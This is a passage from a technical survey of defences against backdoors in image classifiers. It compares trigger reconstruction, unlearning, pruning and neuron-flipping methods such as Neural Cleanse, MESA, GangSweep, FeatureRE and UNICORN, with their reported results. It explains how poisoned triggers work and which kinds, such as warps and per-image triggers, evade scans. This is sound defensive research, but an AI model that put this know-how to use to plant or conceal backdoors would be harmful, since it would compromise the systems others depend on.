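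The largest fall in clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. Fine-tuning on clean images alone lowered accuracy there by 4.5 points, so most of the loss probably came from continuing to train on a small sample rather than from the stamped images. Both Trojan models gained about 8 points. The attack had lowered their accuracy below the original model's 77.2%, and fine-tuning raised it above that level.

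Wang and colleagues did not report recovered accuracy, so these tables don't reveal how many triggered images got their correct label.

### Why clean images nearly cured the Trojan models

Fine-tuning without any stamped images cut attack success from 99.90% to 10.91% on one Trojan model and from 97.60% to zero on the other. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Trojan attack retuning a few chosen neurons, so a clean input that resets those neurons disables it. BadNets trains every layer on poisoned data, which takes much more retraining to undo.

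The design of the Trojan attack supports this explanation. The attacker connects an existing neuron to the target label by retraining only the later layers. In an illustration by Liu, Ma and colleagues, the weight from the neuron to that label rises from 0.5 to 1 while other weights to that label fall to compensate. The network had already learned to use this neuron, so the neuron probably responds to some real faces too. Its weight would then get a gradient from clean images, unlike v in the toy example. The attack had also lowered the models' accuracy by about 6 points, and the errors on real faces produced gradients in those same layers during fine-tuning.

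The experiment doesn't rule out a second possible explanation, that the Trojan models received far more updates in one epoch. Their original training set had 2.6 million images, so a 10% sample contains about 262,000, more than 70 times as many as the traffic-sign sample. The volume of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the YouTube face model got about 37,500 images and kept an attack success rate of 95.10%.

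In either case, the Trojan results are weak evidence that unlearning works with a poor reconstruction. The reconstructed and true triggers had little neuron overlap, and the repair still cut attack success to 3.70% or less, but fine-tuning on clean images alone achieved most of that reduction. Adding the stamped images lowered attack success from 10.91% to 3.70% on the square-trigger model and made no difference on the watermark model.

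### Pruning neurons with the reconstructed trigger

A defender can also use the reconstructed trigger to find and disable the neurons behind the backdoor, which requires no training. Wang and colleagues ran clean and stamped images through the model and ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by the difference in activation. They then set the neurons' outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model no longer responded to the reconstructed trigger.

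On the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons brought attack success to nearly zero and reduced clean accuracy by 5.06 points. As more neurons were pruned, attack success fell similarly with the reconstructed trigger and the true one, so the defender could use the reconstructed trigger to decide when to stop. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but removing only those did not disable it because lower-ranked neurons could still carry the signal.

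The reconstruction greatly changed which neurons the defender removed. Before Neural Cleanse, the same researchers had tried pruning the neurons that were least active on clean images, the idea behind fine-pruning. Yao reports that removing 78.1% of the traffic-sign model's second-to-last layer this way lowered clean accuracy to 60.4%, and the attack still succeeded more than 82.3% of the time.

How well pruning works depends heavily on which layer is pruned. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube face model has only 160 neurons, and many of them are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning that layer until attack success fell to 1.6% lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. In the last convolutional layer, pruning at most 8% of the neurons cut attack success below 1% on all four BadNets models and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

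On the Trojan model with the square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the true trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Most of the neurons identified through the reconstruction were not the ones the true trigger used. A defender with only the reconstructed trigger would have measured 10.1% and might have judged the model nearly safe.

A filter that rejects any input that strongly activates the same neurons had similar trouble. When Wang and colleagues set it to reject 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images on the BadNets models, but 4.3% on one Trojan model and 28.5% on the other.

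Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning gives the best repair of the methods they tried, but their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. For BadNets, pruning the right layer reduced attack success on the two face models to under 1%, compared with 6 to 7% for unlearning, and it lowered accuracy less on traffic signs. Unlearning did far better than pruning on the square-trigger Trojan model, but fine-tuning on clean images would have removed most of that backdoor anyway. Unlearning's practical advantage is that the defender doesn't have to choose a layer or decide which neurons to remove, because training adjusts whichever weights produce the wrong answer.

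### Several triggers, several labels and false alarms

Unlearning also worked on BadNets triggers more complex than a white square. Wang and colleagues gave each pixel of the square a random colour and used the new trigger in all four BadNets tasks. Unlearning cut attack success to below 4.2% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.1 points. In the digit model, it also removed a backdoor that worked only on images of one source class.

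Each search returns a single patch, so removing several triggers for the same label takes repeated rounds. The researchers put nine triggers into one traffic-sign model, all white 4×4 squares with the same target label, in the four corners, on the four edges and in the centre. Each worked more than 90% of the time. One round of scanning and unlearning removed one of them. The researchers then scanned the repaired model again, found another patch because the first no longer worked, and fine-tuned the model on images stamped with the new patch. After three rounds, every trigger succeeded less than 5% of the time. Three rounds also cut the success rate of every trigger to below 1% on digits, 5% on YouTube faces and 4% on PubFig.

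Nine triggers needed only three rounds, so each round after the first must have weakened several at once. Training against some squares weakened the others, perhaps because the squares differed only in position and a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Triggers that look different from one another could need more rounds.

More than one pattern can activate a backdoor, even when the attacker planted a single trigger. Abad and colleagues searched repaired models for new perturbations that moved an image's features along the backdoor direction. These perturbations succeeded more than 90% of the time on models where the defence had cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. But the researchers computed each perturbation for a particular image, which is harder than adding the same patch to every image, and ordinary adversarial examples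 can also fool models that have no backdoor.

A defender who cannot tell which labels have backdoors can repair every label. When all 43 labels of the traffic-sign model had backdoors, fine-tuning on the patches for all the labels reduced average attack success to 2.83%.

Unlearning the patches for clean labels that the scan had wrongly flagged as infected lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. The patch for a clean label exploits some ordinary weakness of the model, and fine-tuning teaches the model to keep its correct answer when that patch appears.

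## Reconstructing many triggers instead of one

Trigger searches that start from different random patterns often end at different patches. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model with one 3×3 trigger and repeated the search with different random seeds. The reconstructed triggers formed a continuous set within the space of all 3×3 patches, and many of them activated the backdoor more often than the attacker's own trigger. Fine-tuning on just one of them may therefore mean using a patch far from the true trigger, so Qiao and colleagues reconstruct the whole set and fine-tune the model on patches drawn from it.

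### The set of valid triggers

Qiao and colleagues call a trigger valid if it can make the backdoored model output the target label. A 3×3 colour patch is 27 numbers, three for each pixel, so it is a point in a 27-dimensional space. The attacker's trigger is one point in this space, but the model learns to respond to a whole region.

When the true trigger was a small black-and-white checkerboard, the region of valid triggers included the checkerboard, the same pattern with black and white swapped, and a range of patterns in between. This may be because the attack placed the trigger at random positions. Shifting a checkerboard by one pixel swaps its colours, so a network that learns to detect alternating pixels would respond to both versions.

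Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, saw the same effect with a different search. They looked for a patch that makes the model give every image the same output, whatever it is, which avoids trying each label in turn. They ran the search from 50 random starting points on each of ten traffic-sign models with 2×2 triggers. All the patches were highly effective, but only some resembled the true trigger, and they usually fell into four to six clusters. The closest of the 50 patches had an average error of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 43 of 255 brightness levels. A defender could not pick out that patch without knowing the true trigger.

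Harikumar and colleagues suggest that the clusters come from poisoned training. The network has to give the same label to genuine members of the target class and stamped images, and in connecting these two very different groups, it also connects other patterns to that label. Abad and colleagues similarly argue that a backdoored model maps many different pixel patterns to one region of feature space.

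### How MESA learns the set

Qiao and colleagues' method, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), trains a generator, a small network that turns random noise into triggers. Generators usually learn by imitating examples, but not even the attacker has a collection of valid triggers. The defender can, however, test any candidate patch t by stamping it on clean images and measuring F(t), the probability that the model gives the target label. MESA uses this probability instead of the attack success rate because a count of successes has no useful gradient.

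For a chosen threshold β, the generator G learns to minimise

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·I

Here z is random noise and G(z) is the trigger generated from it. The first term is a hinge loss, which penalises a trigger only if its probability is below the threshold β. If β is 0.8, a trigger with a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.2, while triggers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95 both have a loss of zero. This term therefore doesn't favour the strongest trigger over others that reach the threshold.

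With this term alone, the generator could produce the same successful patch every time, so the second term rewards variety. I is an estimate of the entropy of the generator's output, which measures how widely the triggers are spread, and α sets the size of the reward.

Entropy is hard to compute for data with many dimensions, so Qiao and colleagues borrow a method from Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. The generator adds no randomness of its own, so its output depends entirely on the noise it receives. They can therefore replace the entropy with the mutual information between noise and trigger, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A second network T, the statistics network, gives a score to each pair of a trigger and a noise sample. The estimate is

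I = average of T(G(z), z) − ln(average of e^T(G(z), z'))

The first average covers triggers paired with the noise that produced them, and the second covers triggers paired with unrelated noise z'. Apart from finite-sample error, the result can't exceed the true mutual information whatever scores T gives, so training T to raise it improves the estimate. T learns to give high scores to matching pairs and low scores to mismatched ones.

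For example, suppose the noise has two equally likely values. If the generator turns them into two different triggers, T can distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones, and the estimate can reach ln 2, or about 0.69. If both values produce the same trigger, matching and mismatched pairs look identical and the estimate can't rise above zero. Four equally likely values with four different triggers would allow ln 4, or about 1.39. Belghazi and colleagues used the same reward on image generators that kept producing only a few kinds of picture.

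The reward's weight, α, must be neither too small nor too large. With β at 0.8 and α at zero, the generator's triggers gathered at a few points. With α at 10, they spread so widely that many no longer worked. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 gave good results.

The "staircase" in MESA's name comes from using several thresholds, with a separate generator trained for each. The sets of triggers that pass these thresholds are nested, so a trigger with a probability of 0.85 belongs to the sets for 0.5 and 0.8 but not for 0.9. Stacking the sets gives a stepped approximation in which stronger triggers sit higher. Qiao and colleagues prove that, with enough thresholds and suitable weights, the steps approach the full distribution of valid triggers. Their experiments used only three thresholds, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and each set mostly contained the next one.

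### Fine-tuning on a changing trigger

MESA requires the target label, so the defender trains a generator for every class and flags any class for which the triggers work. On CIFAR-10, the generated triggers succeeded more than 94.3% of the time on average for the true target and less than 5.8% for the other classes.

This gap is so clear partly because Qiao and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size. Their generator can only produce 3×3 patches, which rarely change an ordinary label, so they don't need an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse. They also assume an opaque patch of fixed shape, but suggest that a future version could handle any shape up to a maximum size by learning a transparency value for each pixel.

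To repair the model, the defender draws new triggers from the generator at each training step and adds one to each image with probability r, keeping the image's correct label. Qiao and colleagues set r to 1%, far below the 20% used in Neural Cleanse. With 8,000 images, about 80 get a trigger in each of the ten epochs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) also samples triggers from a distribution during fine-tuning.

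The aim is to include the true trigger, or something close to it, among the patches. The toy model from the previous section suggests that variety could help even if no patch is close to the true trigger. In that model, the true trigger still gave the target label a probability of 91% after fine-tuning on one poor reconstruction that relied mostly on a second feature.

The defender can also train equally on several such patches, each relying on a different second feature. Training on any of the patches lowers the weight of the trigger feature, but only one patch lowers the weight of each second feature. If training again stops when the patches give the target a probability of 5%, the true trigger gives it a probability of 17% with four patches and 0.1% with ten. Real patches probably overlap more than these do, so the benefit would be smaller.

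A few triggers may also be enough in practice. When Qiao and colleagues combined their three generators, they drew only ten different triggers for the whole repair.

### The test on 51 triggers

Testing every 3×3 trigger would have taken too much compute, so Qiao and colleagues restricted the pixels to black and white, which leaves 2⁹, or 512, patterns. They counted rotations, reflections and colour inversions of a pattern as the same, which reduced the number to 51, and planted each one in its own CIFAR-10 model. Before the repair, the true triggers succeeded between 92.3% and 99.8% of the time.

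For comparison, they also repaired each model with a single reconstructed trigger, found by directly optimising the pixels of one 3×3 patch. They repeated this ten times per model. Because the size was fixed and the fine-tuning was the same, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of using one trigger instead of many, although the single-patch search also ran for only 5 epochs, compared with 50 for the search for many triggers.

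| Fine-tuning trigger | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|
| Many triggers from MESA (β = 0.9) | 1.2% to 5.9%, average 3.4% |
| One reconstructed trigger | 2.4% to 51.4% |
| True trigger | average 2.4% |

The single trigger worked about as well as MESA on some backdoors. On others, its results varied greatly between runs, and in the worst run the attack still succeeded about half the time. A defender who reconstructs only one trigger cannot tell which case applies. MESA's average attack success rate was only one percentage point above the rate with the true trigger.

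Qiao and colleagues got the best results with a threshold of 0.9, but they identified it by testing with the true triggers, which a real defender can't do. The choice made little difference, since attack success stayed below 9.1% for all 51 triggers with any of the three thresholds or with the three generators combined. Qiao and colleagues saw no loss of clean accuracy but did not report recovered accuracy.

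They then tried ten triggers with random colours on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they chose the target labels at random. Attack success after repair was about 2%, similar to the roughly 4% for the black-and-white triggers. Random colours are arguably the easier test, because they almost never produce extreme patterns such as an entirely black square.

All of these triggers were tiny, and the defender knew their size. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a single reconstruction can be unreliable, but much weaker evidence that MESA would work on an unknown trigger.

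### GangSweep: a generator that sees the image

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, train a generator that takes a clean image x instead of noise and returns a change G(x) to add to it. The change can cover the whole image, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger's size. For each possible target label, the generator minimises

‖G(x)‖ + α·max(0, highest other probability − target probability)

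The first term is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. The second term falls to zero once the target label has the highest probability. During training, α switches between 2 and ½, depending on which term is larger. The name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real data. Here the backdoored model replaces the second network, and its weights stay fixed.

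GangSweep's generator makes nearly the same change to every image for the backdoor's target label, and this change resembles the trigger. Its changes for a clean label differ considerably between images. GangSweep identifies the target label by how consistent the changes are and how far they move the model's output. Because it doesn't rely on trigger size, it still found the backdoor when a logo covered 16×16 pixels of a traffic sign, while Neural Cleanse missed logos of 12×12 pixels and larger.

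GangSweep also handled several triggers at once. With white squares in both bottom corners, it found both, while Neural Cleanse found only one. Zhu, Ning and colleagues explain that once the Neural Cleanse search finds one patch that works, it has little left to improve. The size penalty may also play a part. GangSweep's penalty for two squares at half strength is 0.71 times its penalty for one at full strength, whereas the sum of mask values in Neural Cleanse is the same in both cases.

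GangSweep repairs the model by fine-tuning it for three epochs on clean images and on images carrying the generated changes, all with correct labels. In one test, on attacks whose trigger could appear in a mirrored position, GangSweep cut attack success to 0.60%, while repair with the Neural Cleanse patch left it at 74.9%. It also brought attack success below 1% when the trigger was one, two or four squares, or a square placed at random in either bottom corner.

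### DeepInspect: repair without clean images

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, consider a defender who has no clean set at all. They create substitute images through model inversion, which adjusts an input until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. They then train one generator for all labels. It takes noise and a label t and returns a change that should send any image to t. The loss has three parts:

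- a classification error, which is low when the model gives the changed image the label t;
- a term that pushes the model to accept the changed image as genuine;
- a penalty on the size of the change, which applies only above a limit the defender sets.

A single generator scales better to many classes than a separate search for each label. DeepInspect was slower than Neural Cleanse on models with 10 and 43 classes but 9.7 times faster on a face model with 2,622 classes.

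To repair the model, the defender stamps generated triggers on 15% of the substitute images, leaves their labels unchanged, and fine-tunes the model for ten epochs. The table gives the results of both methods as percentages.

| Model | Method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (BadNets) | GangSweep | 99.8 | 0.24 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
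| Traffic signs (BadNets) | GangSweep | 98.9 | 0.15 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (BadNets) | GangSweep | 99.0 | 0.44 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| Faces (Trojan) | GangSweep | 97.1 | 5.60 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet, ten classes (hidden trigger) | GangSweep | 76.8 | 9.60 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| Digits (BadNets) | DeepInspect | 100.0 | 7.4 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | DeepInspect | 98.9 | 8.8 | 96.1 | 97.1 |
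| ImageNet, 1,000 classes (Trojan) | DeepInspect | 98.3 | 9.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Faces (Trojan, square) | DeepInspect | 99.9 | 9.7 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Faces (Trojan, watermark) | DeepInspect | 97.4 | 8.9 | 71.4 | 70.9 |

The hidden-trigger attack poisons images without visibly stamping them or changing their labels. In the accuracy figures for the 1,000-class model, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the model's top five predictions.

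DeepInspect leaves more of the backdoor in place on digits and traffic signs, probably because of its substitute images. Chen, Fu and colleagues report that attack success falls to about 3% when clean data is available. GangSweep's gains in clean accuracy call for some caution. Zhu, Ning and colleagues fine-tuned the face and ImageNet models on their entire validation sets of 2,622 and 1,000 images. They list the same numbers of test images, so they may have measured accuracy on images the models had just trained on.

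Neither DeepInspect nor GangSweep has an equivalent of MESA's entropy term. DeepInspect's generator can ignore its noise input and return the same trigger for a label every time, and GangSweep's triggers vary only with the input image. Using a generator therefore doesn't guarantee that the defender recovers the whole set of valid triggers.

### A later comparison

*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a rival method and tested Neural Cleanse, GangSweep and MESA against older and newer attacks. It used a version of MESA modified with ideas from *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022), a later repair method. On traffic signs with a BadNets trigger, MESA identified only 19% of the backdoored classes, compared with 70% for Neural Cleanse and 80% for GangSweep. MESA's reconstructed triggers still fooled the model 88% of the time, so its main problem in this test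 was telling backdoored classes from clean ones.

All three methods worked poorly when the trigger was a sine wave covering the whole image of a handwritten digit. The triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse caused errors on only 30% of images, compared with 17% for MESA and 6% for GangSweep.

MESA was also by far the slowest. On a face model with 83 people, it took 3,321 seconds per sample, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse and 57 for GangSweep.

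## Reconstructing triggers that are not fixed patches

Most of the searches described so far look for a patch or a change that is nearly the same on every image. An attacker can evade these searches with a warp, a colour filter or a trigger computed separately for each image. FeatureRE (2022) and UNICORN (2023) try to reconstruct such triggers by searching for their effects inside the network as well as on the pixels.

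### What a mask and a pattern cannot express

In the stamping formula, x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t, the mask m and the pattern t are the same for every image, so a pixel's new value depends only on its old value. In a warp, the new value also depends on the neighbouring pixels. WaNet, the warping attack of Nguyen and Tran, stores a small displacement for each pixel and fills the pixel with the value at the displaced position, blending the nearest pixels if that position falls between them.

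Suppose the warp shifts one pixel to the right by half a pixel. In one photograph the pixel has brightness 200 and its right-hand neighbour has 100, so the new value is their average, 150. In another photograph the pixel is again 200 but the neighbour is 240, so the new value is 220. The formula gives the same result for both photographs, whatever m and t are.

The formula can't reproduce some colour changes. It can mix a fixed colour into every pixel, which lowers the contrast, but it can't raise the contrast or brighten the whole image by 20 levels, because any mask value above zero shrinks the differences between images. Even a filter that fits the formula gets a large size penalty. A mask of 0.2 over a 32×32 image has size 205, compared with 16 for an opaque 4×4 square.

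The Input-Aware attack's trigger is even harder to reconstruct, because Nguyen and Tran trained the model to ignore triggers made for a different image. This training works against any search for one patch that works on every image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) argues more generally that Neural Cleanse and similar scans can find only universal perturbations, which are single changes that work on all images.

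### Why the search moves into the network

A generator that takes the image as input, like the one in GangSweep, can make a different change to each image and could therefore produce a warp. But it could also produce ordinary adversarial examples, which work on clean models too, so the defender needs a constraint that favours the backdoor's trigger over them. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, and GangSweep relies on the change being similar across images. Neither constraint suits a warp, which alters pixels all over the image and alters each image differently.

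Another constraint comes from the network's inner layers. Any trigger has to produce a signal there that overrides the content of almost any image, and this signal may stay the same even when the pixel changes vary from image to image.

Searching for the signal directly is difficult because activations, the values that neurons output, have no natural limits, whereas a pixel lies between 0 and 255. In many networks, an attacker could double a layer's activations without changing the network's output by doubling the weights leading into the layer and halving those leading out of it. A search over features alone might also return a combination that no image can produce. FeatureRE therefore searches for a change to the image and a pattern in the features at the same time.

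### The trigger as a plane in feature space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (they are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote *Neural Cleanse*). They start from the fact that a trigger works on a picture of a horse as well as on one of a ship. If the content can vary without changing the answer, then once certain neurons take certain values, the other neurons should no longer affect the answer.

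They describe this with a mask and a pattern, now applied to neurons instead of pixels. Let a be the activations of the last convolutional layer. The feature mask m selects the neurons that carry the backdoor, and t gives the values they take when the trigger is present. The triggered inputs then lie in the set

H = {a : m·a = m·t}

For example, if a layer has three neurons and the backdoor sets the third to 5, H is the plane of all points whose third value is 5, such as (0, 0, 5) and (2, 7, 5). The trigger puts the layer's activations on this plane, and the content of the image determines where on it they fall. The paper calls H a hyperplane, but if the mask selects several neurons, H is strictly the intersection of several hyperplanes.

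To check the idea, the researchers planted six backdoors in CIFAR-10 models, including BadNets, WaNet, SIG and Input-Aware, and plotted the features. Two axes showed the directions in which clean images varied most. The third showed the overall size of the activations of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered inputs had a similar value on the third axis, and clean inputs did not. The plots are suggestive, but the researchers had picked those neurons for their importance to the backdoor, so some separation was to be expected. Inputs with different activations can also have the same value on the third axis.

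### The joint search in FeatureRE

FeatureRE splits the model into two parts. A computes the features from an image, and B computes the output from the features. A separate network F, a U-Net that takes an image and returns an altered image, stands in for the attacker's trigger. For a candidate label y, the search adjusts F and m to minimise

ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t)), where t is the average of m·A(F(x)) over the clean images

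The calculation goes as follows:

1. F alters the clean images.
2. A computes the features of the altered images, and the search averages them at the neurons in the mask. This average is t.
3. The search takes the features of unaltered clean images and replaces the values at the masked neurons with t.
4. B classifies the result, and the error is low if the answer is y.

This applies the same stamping formula to features. It tests whether a few activations taken from altered images can override everything else the network has computed about a clean image.

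Three constraints limit the search:

- **The image must not change much**, ‖F(x) − x‖ ≤ τ₁. Attackers usually want a trigger that people won't notice. The default limit is a mean squared error of 0.15 on rescaled pixel values, which on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 of the 255 brightness levels.
- **The altered images must agree at the masked neurons**, std(m·A(F(x))) ≤ τ₂. The standard deviation of each masked activation across the images has to stay within 0.25, so that the altered images lie close to H.
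- **The mask must be small**, ‖m‖ ≤ τ₃. By default it covers at most 5% of the feature space.

The second constraint ties the image transformation to the plane. Suppose the mask selects one neuron, and F gives it the values 4.9, 5.1, 5.0 and 5.0 on four images. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. Another transformation might give 1, 9, 3 and 7, which also average 5 but have a standard deviation of about 3.2. Both give the same t, and so the same classification error, but only the first reliably produces the backdoor signal.

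The search updates F and then m in each round, for up to 400 epochs. Like Neural Cleanse, it adjusts the penalty weights as it runs, and each penalty applies only while its limit is exceeded.

FeatureRE declares y a target label if t sends more than 80% of clean images to y when it replaces their masked activations. Because this threshold is fixed, it doesn't assume that most labels are clean, as the outlier test in Neural Cleanse does. FeatureRE also borrows a separate test to screen out universal adversarial patterns, which can occur in clean models. The 80% rule applies to the activations after replacement, not to the altered images F(x), so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the model assigns F(x) to y.

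### Detection results

The researchers compared FeatureRE with several scanners, including K-arm, DeepInspect and ABS, which examines individual neurons and derives candidate triggers from suspicious ones. They gave each method ten clean images per class. For each of four attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean models and counted how many each method correctly classified as backdoored or clean.

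| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 83% | 60% | 50% | 93% |
| WaNet | 78% | 73% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-Aware | 58% | 55% | 55% | 95% |

Since half the models were clean, a method that never flagged a model as backdoored would score 50%, as K-arm did on the filter attack. On patches, K-arm was slightly better than FeatureRE, so the feature-space search helped only on the other triggers.

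FeatureRE also scored 95% on SIG and 90% on a patch attack that makes the model label each class as the next one, so that every label is a target. It scored lowest, at 85%, on the Label-Consistent attack, which Wang, Mei and colleagues suspect mixes backdoor and benign features more than the others do. Detection became much less accurate with fewer than ten clean images per class. Average accuracy was 94.75% when they split the model at the last convolutional layer and 86.5% when they split it at the ninth, a difference they attribute to deeper layers separating features more cleanly.

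### Repair by flipping neurons

FeatureRE repairs the model by reversing the sign of the activations of the neurons in the reconstructed feature mask, so an activation of 5 becomes −5. It leaves the rest of the network unchanged and does no fine-tuning.

In the earlier toy model, the trigger set a feature to 1 and raised the target's score from −4 to 4. With the feature's sign reversed, the same trigger lowers the score to −12. A clean image, whose feature is 0, keeps its score. The weight of 8 from the feature to the target label stays in the model, whereas unlearning would reduce it.

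| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filter | 98.98% | 0.29% | 91.30% | 91.26% |
| WaNet | 98.17% | 0.04% | 91.84% | 91.79% |
| Input-Aware | 92.44% | 0.38% | 91.62% | 91.43% |
| SIG | 99.09% | 1.22% | 93.73% | 93.47% |
| Label-Consistent | 86.94% | 2.62% | 93.51% | 92.94% |
| Patch, each class to the next | 92.02% | 1.15% | 93.66% | 92.86% |

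The researchers compared this repair with two that retrain the model, using the first three attacks in the table and WaNet models for handwritten digits and traffic signs. Across these five cases, FeatureRE cut average attack success from 96.76% to about 0.3%. I-BAU, which trains the model against adversarial perturbations, reduced it to 7.29% and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. NAD, which fine-tunes the model under the guidance of a second network, reduced it to 40.14% and lowered clean accuracy by more than 17 points. The setting favoured FeatureRE, though, because a network fine-tuned on very few images can easily overfit, while flipping neurons involves no training. On CIFAR-10, the clean set had only 100 images in total.

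The size of the mask determined whether the flip worked. On WaNet models, a mask covering 1% of the feature space left attack success at 57.75%, while a mask covering 2% reduced it to 0.50%. With a 7% mask, clean accuracy began to fall, from about 91.8% to 90.1%.

The paper doesn't report recovered accuracy, and the researchers never used F to make stamped images for unlearning. Their results are good evidence that the search finds neurons the backdoor depends on, but they don't show whether F's images would work as training data.

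### UNICORN: finding the space where the trigger is simple

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, a paper by four of the five FeatureRE researchers, keep the mask and pattern but allow them to apply to a different representation of the image. They define a stamped image as

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

The function φ converts the image into another form, the mask and pattern act on that form, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. For an ordinary patch, φ leaves the image unchanged, so the formula reduces to the usual one.

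A colour tint shows how this helps. Suppose the trigger keeps each pixel's average brightness but sets red 20 levels above the average, green equal to it and blue 20 below. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 100, 120 and 140 has an average of 120 and becomes 140, 120 and 100. A pixel with values 100, 50 and 30 has an average of 60 and becomes 80, 60 and 40. Red starts at 100 in both cases but ends at 140 in one and 80 in the other, so no fixed mask and pattern in pixels can reproduce the tint. If φ describes each pixel by its average and its three differences from that average, the trigger becomes a fixed pattern, (20, 0, −20), with a mask that covers the differences and leaves the average alone.

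The defender doesn't know the right φ, so UNICORN learns it. Two U-Nets, P and Q, stand in for φ and φ⁻¹, and the search adjusts both networks together with m and t. It minimises the error ℓ(y, f(x')), so that the model assigns the altered image itself to label y. The constraints are:

- **Q must undo P**, ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < α, with α = 0.01. Without a mask and pattern, the image should come back almost unchanged.
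- **The mask must be small**, ‖m‖ < β, where β is 10% of the transformed space.
- **The stamped image must look like the original**, SSIM(x', x) > 0.85. SSIM is a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. When the researchers removed this limit, the search returned images whose content was hard to make out.
- **The backdoor signal must work without the rest of the image's features.** This is the counterpart of FeatureRE's plane.

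For the last constraint, a second mask m' selects up to 10% of the activations in the last convolutional layer. The search combines these activations from a stamped image with the remaining ones from a different clean image, and the rest of the network classifies the combination. The error for label y must stay below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of at least 61%.

The researchers tested this separation directly on a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor. They kept the activations most sensitive to the trigger and replaced the rest with activations from 100 random clean images. The model still gave the target label 95.32% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the FeatureRE plots, but it covers only one simple attack.

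### How well UNICORN's triggers work

The experiments covered eight attacks. Three work directly on pixels (a patch, Blended and SIG), three apply Instagram filters, and the others are WaNet and BppAttack, the attack that reduces the number of colours. With ten clean images per class, the researchers reconstructed a trigger and measured how often it worked on images the search had not used. These are the results for one CIFAR-10 network:

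| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blended | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| SIG | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 97.50% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 99.33% |

UNICORN's triggers succeeded 95.60% of the time on average across nine network designs and two datasets. The lowest success rate was 82.29%, for BppAttack on a small network designed for mobile devices.

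Both of UNICORN's additions seem necessary. On a different CIFAR-10 network, removing the separation constraint cut average success from about 94% to 65%, probably because the search fitted the few clean images it had instead of the backdoor. Adding the same constraint to Neural Cleanse only raised its success on the 1977 filter from 63.63% to 70.35%, because Neural Cleanse's formula could not express the filter.

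UNICORN compared the network's activations on the reconstructed and true triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.88 for a patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for BppAttack, a colour-reduction attack. The reconstructions for the last two fooled the model nearly as often as the others, even though they resembled the true triggers less.

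UNICORN flags a model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger for any label succeeds more than 90% of the time. In tests on 40 models per attack, it classified 95% correctly for patches, 97.5% for the 1977 filter and 92.5% for WaNet. K-arm classified all 40 correctly for patches but 50% for the filter. However, on one large CIFAR-10 network the reconstructed trigger for WaNet succeeded 84.45% of the time, so UNICORN's 90% threshold would have missed the backdoor.

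Wang, Mei and colleagues mention backdoor removal as a use for reconstructed triggers, but they did not test this, either by unlearning or by flipping neurons. The evidence that UNICORN can supply useful training images is therefore indirect and comes from the similarity of the activations.

### What both methods still assume

Both methods replace the assumption of a small patch with assumptions about how the trigger behaves. FeatureRE assumes a modest change to the image that sets a few neurons to nearly constant values. UNICORN assumes an invertible transformation under which the trigger becomes a small mask and pattern. Xu, Huang and colleagues argue in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (2024) that a defender who knows nothing about the attack has to guess the trigger's form in advance, and that a wrong guess produces features unlike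 those of the true trigger.

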